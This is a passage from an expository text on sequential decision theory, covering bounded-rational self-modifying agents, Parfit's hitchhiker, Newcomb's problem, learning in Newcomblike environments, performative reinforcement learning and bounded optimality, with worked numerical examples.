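Realistic agents are safe in this model because each program chooses its successor perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study what happens when programs choose imperfectly. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its expected total discounted utility is within ε of the best possible.

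Suppose that a self-modifying agent is an ε-optimiser at the start. They prove that by step t its expected loss, measured from that step on, is at most

min(ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1−γ)).

A loss of δ that begins at step t is discounted to γ^{t−1}δ at the start. This must be at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^{t−1}, which grows exponentially with t. The second term is the most any agent could lose, because utilities can't exceed 1 per step.

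With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can get is 10. If ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.29 at step 11, 0.91 at step 22 and the full 10 at step 45. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. Adapted to these numbers, their construction is a chain of programs that earns 1 at every step up to 44 and nothing afterwards. Everything after step 44 is worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097 at the start, so the agent is within 0.1 of the best at that point, even though it is as bad as possible from step 45 on.

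They contrast this with an agent that can't modify itself, whose loss stays at ε. But a single fixed program could also earn 1 at each of the first 44 steps and nothing afterwards, and it would also start within 0.1 of the best. The contrast therefore depends on assuming that the fixed program is nearly optimal in every situation it could meet. The self-modifying agent needs to be nearly optimal only at the start, and nothing guarantees that its later programs will be as competent. That seems a fair description of the danger, but the two agents differ in what we assume about them as well as in what they can do.

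How bad this is depends on the date from which we evaluate it. Evaluated from the start, the agent's loss is at most ε by definition. Tětek and colleagues think the later losses matter if we care about the distant future and discount it only to make the calculation manageable. They add that these are worst cases, which not every such agent will reach, but they find the prospect worrying in the long term.

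Other imperfections don't get worse over time. If an agent maximises perfectly but has slightly wrong information, its successors will be just as good by its own standards. Tětek and colleagues prove limits for three kinds of error. For the first two, the figures below use γ = 0.9, where the most utility an agent can get is 10.

| What the agent has wrong | Limit on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
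| Each step's utility, by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 for ε = 0.01 |
| The probabilities of observations, by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 for ε = 0.01 |
| The discount factor, which is too low | A longer formula | 87 out of 100 for 0.9 instead of 0.99 |

The last figure shows that a constant loss can still be very large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by good ones forever. With a factor of 0.99, the second option is worth almost fourteen times as much as the first.

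Setting ε to 0 in the first bound gives back the theorem about realistic agents, but only "almost surely", meaning except for observations with probability zero. Tětek and colleagues claim that the original theorem, which allows no exceptions, is false as stated. However, both papers define beliefs so that every observation has a positive probability. No finite sequence of observations then has probability zero, so the correction matters only if we relax that definition.

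### Who chooses the first program?

The second repair lets an agent choose its next program, but the program that makes that choice is part of b. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the policy in force at date t determines both the world action and the successor. So g(b) is now a pair, and the present brain determines both parts. Given (e,b), Ines either resolves on date 0 or doesn't, and the state again rules out the alternative. We could add another program to choose the one that chooses the successor, but it would also be part of b.

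Everitt and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the first policy is optimal, and Hibbard stops it by defining his agent as one that maximises. Hibbard notes that his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that their model also separates the agent from the world and represents self-modification by special actions. Without that separation, they say, it may not be possible to define what counts as a self-modification. For example, we can describe Ines's resolution as a new program or as a new memory that her old program reads, and her brain does the same thing either way.

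A program inside b also can't judge its possible successors perfectly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking program can always finish and approve a proposed successor exactly when it is better than the present program. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1, and the present program outputs 0. For any checker that always finishes, there is a successor that runs the checker on its own code, outputs 0 if the checker approves it, and outputs 1 if the checker rejects it. The checker therefore either approves a successor that is no better than the present program or rejects one that is better.

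Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the checker may be wrong up to a third of the time. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can decide about other programs. Their result also doesn't rule out cautious checkers, since one that rejects everything never approves a bad successor. If we limit how long programs run and how many successors the checker must consider, it can try them all. But it then judges them only by their performance within the limit, and a series of approved changes can raise that score every time while real performance falls. A realistic agent that values every successor correctly is therefore an idealisation that no computer program could fully match.

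One could give up the outside chooser altogether. Wyeth and Hutter describe a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is just a pattern of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment. The model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

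We can still compare states without an outside chooser, because the equation without a maximum gives a value to every pair (e,b), including pairs that differ only in the brain. By the weights of date 0, Ines reaching date 1 with a brain that will do the return is better by 2 than her reaching it with one that won't. An engineer choosing a robot's first program can use such a comparison directly, because the engineer's choice isn't part of the robot's b. Ines has no engineer. If she makes the comparison herself, that is another event in her brain, and whether it leads her to resolve depends on the brain she already has.

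## What if others respond to the policy itself?

We assumed that Ines kept her resolution private, so it could help her only by changing what she did later. But other people can often tell what someone is likely to do, and they may act on that before the person does. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is an example.

Suppose Hugo is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay once they arrive. Nobody can force Hugo to pay, so the driver takes him only if he predicts that Hugo will pay. Rescue is worth 1,000 to Hugo and the payment costs him 1. The driver's prediction is right with probability q, whether or not Hugo is going to pay.

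Hugo's only decision comes in town. By then he has been rescued, so he ends up with 999 if he pays and 1,000 if he doesn't. By backward induction he should not pay. But if that is his policy, he reaches town only if the driver mispredicts him. If the driver predicts correctly with probability q, the policy of not paying is worth (1 − q) × 1,000 and the policy of paying is worth q × 999. When q = 0.9, not paying is worth 100 and paying is worth 899.1. The two are equal when q is about 0.5003, so paying is the better policy even if the driver's predictions are barely better than chance.

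### Where the proof breaks

In the proof that no policy beats the Bellman solution, we replaced a policy's later choices with better ones and left the transition probabilities as they were. Hugo is in a policy-dependent environment, where the probability of the next state depends on the policy as well as on the action. We can write it as T(s'|s,a,π), and a policy's value is then

V_t^π(s) = u(s,t) + Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a,π) V_{t+1}^π(s').

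For the policy of paying, this gives 0.9 × 999 = 899.1. If we replace paying with keeping the money, which is the better action once Hugo is in town, and leave T unchanged, we get 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. No policy achieves 900, because changing the later action also changes the earlier probability of rescue. If Hugo's policy is to keep his money, that probability is 0.1 and the expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

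The same thing happens with choices that Hugo never gets to make. Some of Omar's policies tied for best because they differed only in situations he couldn't reach. But if Hugo's driver never makes a mistake, a Hugo who wouldn't pay never reaches town, because of what he would have done there.

### Committing before the driver looks

Suppose Hugo can guarantee that he will pay by committing before the driver assesses him. We add one bit to the state to record whether he has committed. If he has, his only action in town is to pay, and the driver rescues him with probability 0.9. If he hasn't, he keeps his money in town, and the driver rescues him with probability 0.1. The transitions now depend only on the state and the action, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies again. Committing is worth 899.1 − 100 = 799.1, minus any utility he loses by committing.

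We proved earlier that a lock is worthless to an agent whose evaluation never changes, if the lock changes only the agent's options. Hugo's evaluation doesn't change, since he prefers more money to less both in the desert and in town. His commitment is valuable because it also changes what the driver does.

For this to work, the commitment has to meet several conditions:

- It must be real. If Hugo only says that he will pay, the driver still predicts correctly nine times out of ten that he won't, and Hugo still gets 100.
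- The driver must be able to detect it. If Hugo changes inwardly but looks the same as before, the driver still rescues him with probability 0.1. He then gets 0.1 × 999 = 99.9, slightly less than if he had not committed.
- It must still bind him in town. A sincere resolution that fades on the journey is worth no more than an empty promise if the driver can foresee that it will fade.

The last condition depends on what the driver predicts. A driver who could detect only Hugo's present sincerity would rescue him even if his resolve to pay was going to fade. In that case Hugo would get 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, more than if he paid.

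A resolution can be valuable even if it might not hold. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for a predictor facing an agent that acts randomly. By this formula, if Hugo will pay with probability p, the driver rescues him with probability p(2q − 1) + (1 − q). Suppose his resolutions are as reliable as Ines's, which hold 70% of the time. With q = 0.9, his chance of rescue is 0.66 and he can expect 0.66 × 999.3 ≈ 660.

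We can do without the special action by putting Hugo's whole brain into the state, as we did with Ines, but then we can't keep both his free choice in town and the driver's accuracy. The driver now responds to b, which is part of the present state, so the transitions no longer depend on a policy. But the Bellman equation still treats Hugo's action in town as free, so his best action is to keep his money whatever state his brain is in. The driver would rescue people whose brains showed that they would pay, and none of them would pay, which contradicts the assumption that he is usually right. To keep that assumption, we have to let b determine what Hugo does in town.

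### When the prediction has already been made

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor predicts an agent's choice before the agent makes it. The agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

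Taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. But agents who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

The same paper adds a contract to the problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to bind itself to a $2,000 penalty if it takes both boxes, which makes taking one box better by $1,000. If the agent signs before the prediction, the predictor foresees one-boxing and fills the opaque box, so the agent ends up with $700,000.

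If the agent signs after the prediction, the contract cannot affect what is in the box. Suppose the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. It expects $501,000 from taking both boxes without a contract, but only $200,000 from signing and taking one. Even a free contract would cost it $1,000, because the agent would have to leave the transparent box behind. Hugo's commitment would also be useless if the driver had decided before Hugo could act.

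### Causal and evidential values

An agent with no contract still has to decide how many boxes to take. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect on learning that the agent has taken it. *Sequential Extensions* turns both into recursive equations like Bellman's. Let h be the history so far, o the next observation, and z a hidden fact such as the contents of the box. The value of taking action a is

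V(h,a) = Σ_o P(o) [u(o) + V(h,a,o)],

where V(h,a,o) is the value of the action that the agent will choose next. The theories differ in the probability they use for P(o):

- Causal: Σ_z P(z|h) P(o|z,h,a)
- Action-evidential: Σ_z P(z|h,a) P(o|z,h,a)

The causal and evidential versions differ only in whether the agent's belief about z takes account of the action it is considering. A third version, policy-evidential, also treats the agent's planned later actions as evidence. There is no separate policy-causal version, because in the causal theory the actions under consideration are never evidence about z.

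If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential value of $990,000 and two-boxing has an evidential value of $11,000. If the agent starts from even odds that the box is full, the causal values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. The evidential agent therefore takes one box and doesn't need the $300,000 contract. The causal agent buys the contract if it can do so before the prediction.

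The even odds understate the contract's value. If the causal agent knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor is 99% reliable, it should expect the box to be empty, so refusing the contract is worth only $11,000. It should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for the contract rather than $499,000.

The evidential theory does badly in other cases. Suppose a parasite makes people sick and makes them like cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people do it more often. In the paper's version, petting has an evidential value of −7 and a causal value of −4, while not petting has an evidential value of −2 and a causal value of −5. The evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure because petting the kitten would be evidence of infection.

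In a sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If it doesn't go, it may meet a kitten, which neither kind of evidential agent would pet. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't go.

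Here, as with Hugo, a plan for later changes the probability of something earlier. But the driver responds to Hugo's policy, whereas the agent's plan has no effect on whether the parasite is present. We can't distinguish these cases just by seeing that a probability varies with the policy.

Evidential reasoning doesn't lead Hugo to pay once he is in town either. In another variation on Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under the policy-evidential calculation, looking and then taking one box whatever it sees is worth $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But an agent that has seen the million will take both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it won't follow that policy. Evidential agents therefore prefer not to look. Hugo is in a similar position in town, because he already knows that the driver took him there. Not paying can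 no longer be evidence that the driver left him behind, so he keeps his money under the evidential theory, as he does under the causal one.

### What learning agents settle on

So far, the agents have known how their environment responds to their policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to learn from experience. One of its examples is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers compare careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so careful driving looks good. Once the makers have sold many careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting in front of them.

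A Newcomblike decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor, and transition and reward functions that may depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a related model in which parts of the environment, called dependants, have policies that are functions of the agent's policy. A dependant whose policy is always the same as the agent's is in effect a copy of the agent.

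In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the agent is to take one box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The second box always contains 5. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole is worth

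p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box is the best policy, worth 10. But the Bellman equation doesn't hold for it, because taking both boxes would yield 15 under that policy. A policy is ratifiable if each of its actions is best assuming the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is always taking both boxes, which is worth 5.

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state, update those estimates from experience, and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate for that policy. If the policy used an action that was worse than another, the better action would eventually have the higher estimate, and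 the learner would change its policy.

Suppose a learner starts by taking one box almost every time. It occasionally tries taking both, gets 15, and raises its estimate for that action. As it takes both more often, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and payoffs fall for both actions. Two-boxing always yields 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner never has a reason to go back. Its payoff drops from nearly 10 per round to 5.

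The result depends on the learner never ceasing to explore. Without that assumption, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions a learner keeps taking must be equally good. A learner that always takes one box meets this condition trivially, and it could continue indefinitely because it never finds out what taking both boxes would pay.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the agent will go. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability p, and Death independently goes there with the same probability, the agent's policy is worth 20p(1 − p). Tossing a fair coin is worth 5, and always choosing the same city is worth 0. The coin toss is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The agent therefore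 gains by choosing randomly, which, as we saw, never happens in ordinary problems.

A learner may still fail to find this policy. One common kind of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small and shrinking share of random trials. The theorem allows it to converge only to an even mix of the two cities, which it never plays, so it doesn't converge at all. Softmax learners, which choose actions with higher estimates more often, can mix. In experiments with an uneven version of the problem, they reliably found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

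Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Near that policy, a softmax learner's experience pushes it away, and they prove that it almost surely never converges. They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, but they have only simulations to support this.

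Several policies may also be ratifiable. Suppose two players share a policy, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because a player who tries *a* alone gets nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that settles on *b* and gets 1 when 2 is available.

All this depends on what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade prediction by randomising. We can then model the problem as an ordinary decision process in which taking one box usually leads to a million, and a learner that tries both actions will come to prefer taking one box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because someone who has a program's source code may know its action probabilities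 without knowing each random draw.

### Stable policies and optimal ones

Machine-learning researchers have studied much the same problem under the name performative reinforcement learning. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced a framework in which the learner's policy affects both rewards and transitions. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. Apart from refinements about states the agent never reaches, this is the same as ratifiability.

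A performatively optimal policy has the highest value when the environment responds to it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that such a policy may not be stable. One-boxing in Bell and colleagues' problem is optimal in this sense but not stable, because if the box stayed full whatever the agent did, the agent would do better to take both boxes.

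Mandal and colleagues look for a stable policy by repeated retraining, each time finding the best policy for the current environment and then letting the environment respond. They prove that this converges under certain assumptions if the objective includes a regulariser, an added term that favours some policies over others. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these assumptions strong because they limit how sharply rewards and transitions may respond to a change of policy.

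Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their method estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the total, including the effect of the environment's response, then moves the policy in the direction that raises the total. They prove that the method gets close to an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and the regulariser is strong compared with the environment's response.

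Their regulariser rewards the agent for choosing randomly, so the "optimal" policy is the one with the highest total including this reward. Suppose we add 5 times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the payoff in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. The optimal policy then takes one box about 73% of the time and earns 8.66 from the boxes, while the stable policy takes one box 27% of the time and earns 6.34. The regulariser brings the two policies closer together, but the optimal policy now earns less than the 10 it would earn by always taking one box.

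Aryal and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing whole policies instead of actions. Their agent evaluates each policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses, and they test it on a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box may contain $10 and the transparent one contains $1. Taking one box is the best policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent does so. But the agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the worst-case rule doesn't affect its choice. An agent that maximised expected value over the same policies would choose the same one. The program also handles only problems with a single state, so it hasn't yet been tested on a choice like Hugo's, which comes after the driver has acted.

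### Newcomb's problem and the central bank

In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, the economist Basil Halperin argues that none of this calls for a new decision theory. Halperin says the question "one box or two?" is incomplete until we specify when the agent decides. Before the prediction, an agent that can commit should commit to taking one box, but once the boxes are on the table, it should take both. Standard theory gives both answers, and Halperin thinks the problem seems paradoxical because people switch between the two times without noticing.

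Halperin compares the problem to one in monetary policy that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977. A central bank wants low inflation and high employment. Once workers and firms have agreed wages in the expectation of low inflation, the bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected. But workers and firms foresee this, so they expect high inflation and set wages accordingly. The bank then gets high inflation without the extra employment. Halperin credits Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter with pointing out in 1982 that the two problems rank their outcomes in the same order:

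| Outcome | Newcomb's problem | Central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Best | The box is full and the agent takes both | The public expects low inflation and the bank raises it |
| Second | The box is full and the agent takes one | The public expects low inflation and the bank keeps it low |
| Third | The box is empty and the agent takes both | The public expects high inflation and gets it |
| Worst | The box is empty and the agent takes one | The public expects high inflation and the bank keeps it low |

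A bank that can bind itself to low inflation gets the second outcome, and one that decides afresh gets the third. Hugo's problem has the same structure, and Halperin classifies it as dynamic inconsistency too.

This agrees with our result for Hugo. Once we included his commitment as an action with its own effect on the driver, the ordinary Bellman equation gave the right answer at each date. But Halperin also compares Newcomb's problem to planning to eat half a cookie and then eating all of it, which resembles Ines's tax return more than Hugo's ride. Ines changes her plan because she weighs the same consequences differently on the day, so consistent discounting would solve her problem. It would not help Hugo, the central bank or the agent in Newcomb's problem, who want the same things throughout but whose best action changes because the other party has already responded.

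Halperin advises people to become one-boxers today, for instance by adopting a moral code, in case anyone ever offers them the boxes. As with Ines's resolution, this won't work for someone who chooses afresh regardless of what they resolved earlier, and a good predictor will know that.

### An agent with no earlier date

Halperin's two answers suit an agent that can act at both dates, but the agent may never have had a chance to act at the earlier one. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain last year, before the agent had heard of the problem, and filled the box or left it empty then. The agent could not have considered a commitment in time, so it can only apply the second answer and take both boxes. If the predictor foresaw this, the agent gets $1,000.

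Halperin can accept this result and deny that it counts against the theory. On this view, the agent's misfortune is that the predictor scanned it at the wrong time, and now that the contents are fixed, leaving $1,000 behind would only make things worse. Arntzenius and colleagues defended Eve similarly, blaming her expulsion on her inability to bind herself. *Sequential Extensions* argues instead that getting the most utility is what counts, so taking one box is the winning choice because one-boxers end up richer. The two sides agree about what each kind of agent will receive, but disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it adds once the contents are fixed or by how agents who choose that way tend to fare.

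Halperin suspects that researchers looking for a new decision theory really want one that never leads to time inconsistency, whatever the agent's preferences and environment. Halperin thinks this search is hopeless, but has no proof that such a theory is impossible. Halperin also objects that some proposed models implicitly assume commitment. In these models, players submit computer programs that can read one another. The players can commit because they can't rewrite their programs after the others have read them.

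Readers who replied to Halperin argued that this assumption may be true for computer programs, since a program that can rewrite its own code can bind itself. One of them added that someone who builds an AI system always chooses beforehand, and so should want it to take one box. But that doesn't tell the builder which algorithm to use. A program that picks the available action with the highest estimated utility at the moment of decision will take both boxes. The builder needs a different decision method that also works efficiently on problems nobody anticipated.

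## What if thinking has a cost or memory fails?

A decision method has to run on something physical, such as a brain or a computer, which takes time and energy and can lose information. Either limit can make the best policy differ from taking the best action in each state, even if nobody is trying to predict the agent.

### When finding the best action is a mistake

Suppose Lena has ten parcels to deliver. For each one she can keep to the main roads, which is worth 5, or take the best route, which is worth 6, but finding it takes planning that subtracts 2. She gets 10 × (6 − 2) = 40 if she finds the best route every time, and 10 × 5 = 50 if she always keeps to the main roads.

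Yet the best route is the best action for every parcel. A policy in our sense can name the best route for each address, and that policy is worth 60. The Bellman equation selects it because the equation leaves out the effort of finding the maximum. Lena has to work out each route before she can follow the policy, which lowers her total to 40. The exchange argument swapped a worse action for a better one and left everything else the same, but she can't make that swap without also losing 2.

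In *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* (2025), Christopher King draws a general conclusion from problems like this. ("Bounded rationality" is Herbert Simon's term for the rationality of agents with limited knowledge and computing power.) King compares two definitions of a rational agent. Under the first, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, while under the second, it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

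If thinking uses no resources, the Bellman equation makes choosing the best policy equivalent to choosing the best action at each step. If the policy has to be an algorithm that uses up resources, the two can differ, and choosing the best action at each step may not be well defined. There may be no algorithm that always finds the best action, and which action is best may depend on how much computing the agent has already done. For example, if computing gives off heat, an agent on a very hot day might do better to think less. King concludes that we can call a whole policy boundedly rational, but not a single action.

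King's main example uses SHA-3, a standard function that scrambles its input and is very hard to run backwards. The agent sees 512 scrambled bits and has to guess how many times the letter *e* occurs when the input is written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and *a* to *f*. King gives one string for which the answer, and so the best guess, is 10. An agent with realistic computing power couldn't find that answer, and there are far too many strings to store all the answers.

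King suspects that always making the same guess is close to the best policy, and proposes 32. That number seems to be a mistake. An input of 512 bits has 128 hexadecimal digits, and on average one in sixteen of them is an *e*, so the guess should be 8. It would be right about one time in seven.

A program that happened to store King's string could answer "10" at no cost. So whether "10" is a sensible answer depends on the program and on the other strings it has to handle.

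One reader objected that SHA-3 can give the same output for different inputs, so "the input" isn't well defined. Specifying the alphabetically first input wouldn't help, because someone who knew one input still couldn't be sure it came first. Using a scrambling function that never gives two inputs the same output would avoid the problem without changing the argument, though King leaves the formal proof as an exercise. Lena's case doesn't need a proof, because we stipulated the cost of planning.

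### Making thinking an action

We could reply that planning a route is something Lena does, so it belongs on her list of actions. Suppose each delivery starts in the state *unplanned*. There she can take the main roads for 5, or pay 2 to reach the state *planned*, where the best route gives her 6. Then

V(unplanned) = max(5, −2 + 6) = 5.

She should take the main roads, and the total for ten deliveries is 50. The Bellman equation now gives the right answer.

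But Lena has to solve this larger problem, and the equation doesn't account for the effort of finding the new maximum either. That omission didn't matter while all the parcels were alike. Suppose instead that the best route is worth 10 for five of the parcels and is no better than the main roads for the other five. Her options are now as follows.

| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Always take the main roads | 50 |
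| Always plan | 55 |
| Plan only where it helps, if she can tell for free | 65 |
| Plan only where it helps, if telling costs 1.5 per parcel | 50 |

If the equation leaves out the effort of telling the parcels apart, its solution is to plan only where planning helps. But when that effort counts as 1.5, she does better to plan every route without first checking whether planning is worthwhile.

We could add *ask whether to plan* as an action, and solving the equation would then correctly rule it out. But comparing these three options also takes thought, so we would need another action for that, and so on without end. The state also grows at each stage, because it has to record what Lena has worked out so far.

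The transition function must also assign a probability to each possible result of a calculation, even though logic already determines the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π. Under the standard theory, that person should compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that adjusting the theory to account for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

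I. J. Good replied in 1983 by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals only part of the information. One can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without being logically inconsistent, so it is legitimate to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. This doesn't determine how long to think before betting.

Another approach is to modify the Bellman equation for agents that optimise only approximately. Stahl (2017) does this in *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules*, and proves that the modified equation has a solution and that every behavioural rule solves infinitely many problems of this kind. So if we don't know an agent's utilities, we learn very little from finding that its behaviour satisfies the modified equation, just as we learned very little from finding that it maximises some utility over histories.

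### Choosing a program instead of an action

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) avoid the regress by optimising over programs. They distinguish an agent function, which gives an action for every sequence of observations, from a program, which produces actions on a particular machine. Lena's policy worth 60 is an agent function that no program available to her can carry out.

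Let L_M be the set of programs that machine M can run, and let V(l,M,E) be the expected utility of running program l on M in a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l,M,E).

A program's value already accounts for the time it spends thinking, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that takes far too long to find the perfect move loses on time, which lowers its value. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best.

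Russell and Subramanian contrast this with choosing the best amount and kind of thinking separately for each decision, which is often harder than making the decision itself. They note that the two approaches coincide if we design the agent for a single decision in a single situation. For example, the best program for King's string alone just prints "10".

They work out the best program for some simple cases in which the agent has several procedures, each with a quality q and a running time t. If each unit of time lowers utility by c, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. In Lena's original problem, the main roads give 5 − 0 = 5 and planning gives 6 − 2 = 4, so she should use the main roads. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the best procedure that finishes in time.

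When the deadline is uncertain, an agent may do better with a faster procedure that gives a lower-quality answer. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and the agent then has to use the best answer it has. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three procedures give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 after 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Running only the slowest one gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time with probability 0.3. Running only the middle one gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so does running the quickest one followed by the middle one.

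Limits on a program can also work like a commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players without such limits know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines with few enough internal states compared with the number of rounds. For example, a machine with fewer internal states than there are rounds can't count to the last round, so it can't be programmed to defect there.

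Bounded optimality ignores the time and computation a designer needs to find the best program for an agent. That search is very hard. An eight-megabyte memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which is best at chess. Sanmay Das argues that bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design, but acknowledges that finding the best program is usually intractable and that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face.

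Lena has no designer, but she can occasionally review her habits. Suppose in her original problem she has been planning every route, and a review costing 6 would lead her to switch to the main roads. Switching gains her 1 per parcel, so the review is worthwhile if she has more than six parcels left. She still has to judge whether to hold the review, so the regress remains. But one review can improve many decisions, so a rough guess about whether to hold it may be good enough.

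We can evaluate Lena's habits without assuming that she has made these calculations. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, treats such verdicts as conditional claims that a certain way of proceeding is the best an agent can do, given its limits and what counts as things going well for it.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Chess players usually calculate a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, generalizes this method using decision trees, which show each choice and chance event as a branching point. Where the agent stops calculating, it cuts the tree and writes in a subjective evaluation, its estimate of the value backward induction would have given there. It can then use backward induction on the remaining tree. Some game-playing programs make these estimates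 by playing many partly random games from a position and averaging the scores.

After each decision, the agent discards the branches it can no longer reach. This frees capacity to look further ahead or to add possibilities the agent had missed. Hammond calls such additions *enlivenment*. The agent then solves the new tree and makes its next decision.

An agent like this can abandon a plan even though its utilities haven't changed. Suppose it heads for a position that it estimates is worth 8. When it arrives, it calculates more deeply and finds that continuing as planned is worth only 3, while another option is worth 5. It should switch, and if it had been locked into the original plan, it would have got 3 instead of 5. Recalculating harmed Ines because she used new weights, but this agent uses the same weights with a better estimate.

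Hammond gives the example of a 2006 chess game in which the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, overlooked that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him in one move. Kramnik had calculated the fatal line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond suggests that Kramnik was so fixed on the plan that he failed to update his picture of the position.

Sometimes the enlarged tree contains a commitment device. Hammond retells the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Suppose reaching home early is worth 10, reaching home late 6, and dying −100. Earlier sailors knew of only two options, a short route past the island that they expected to be worth 10 and a detour worth 6, so they took the short route and died.

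Circe warns Odysseus that no sailor has ever had the willpower to leave after hearing the song, so the detour becomes the better option. She then suggests plugging everyone's ears with wax, which gets them home early, an outcome worth 10. Finally, she suggests that the crew use the wax but tie Odysseus to the mast with his ears open. If hearing the song and getting home is worth 15 to him, this is his best option.

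An agent with a limited model may fail to precommit because it has never thought of a way to do so, or because it doesn't know that it will need to. The formalism can assign a value to a lock, such as Odysseus tying himself to the mast, once the lock is in the decision tree. But Odysseus couldn't have chosen it before Circe suggested it, however carefully he solved his tree, because it wasn't there yet.

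An agent that truncates the tree still has to spend effort deciding where to cut it and how carefully to estimate what is missing. Hammond also acknowledges that the theory can't help with surprises the agent hasn't allowed for at all.

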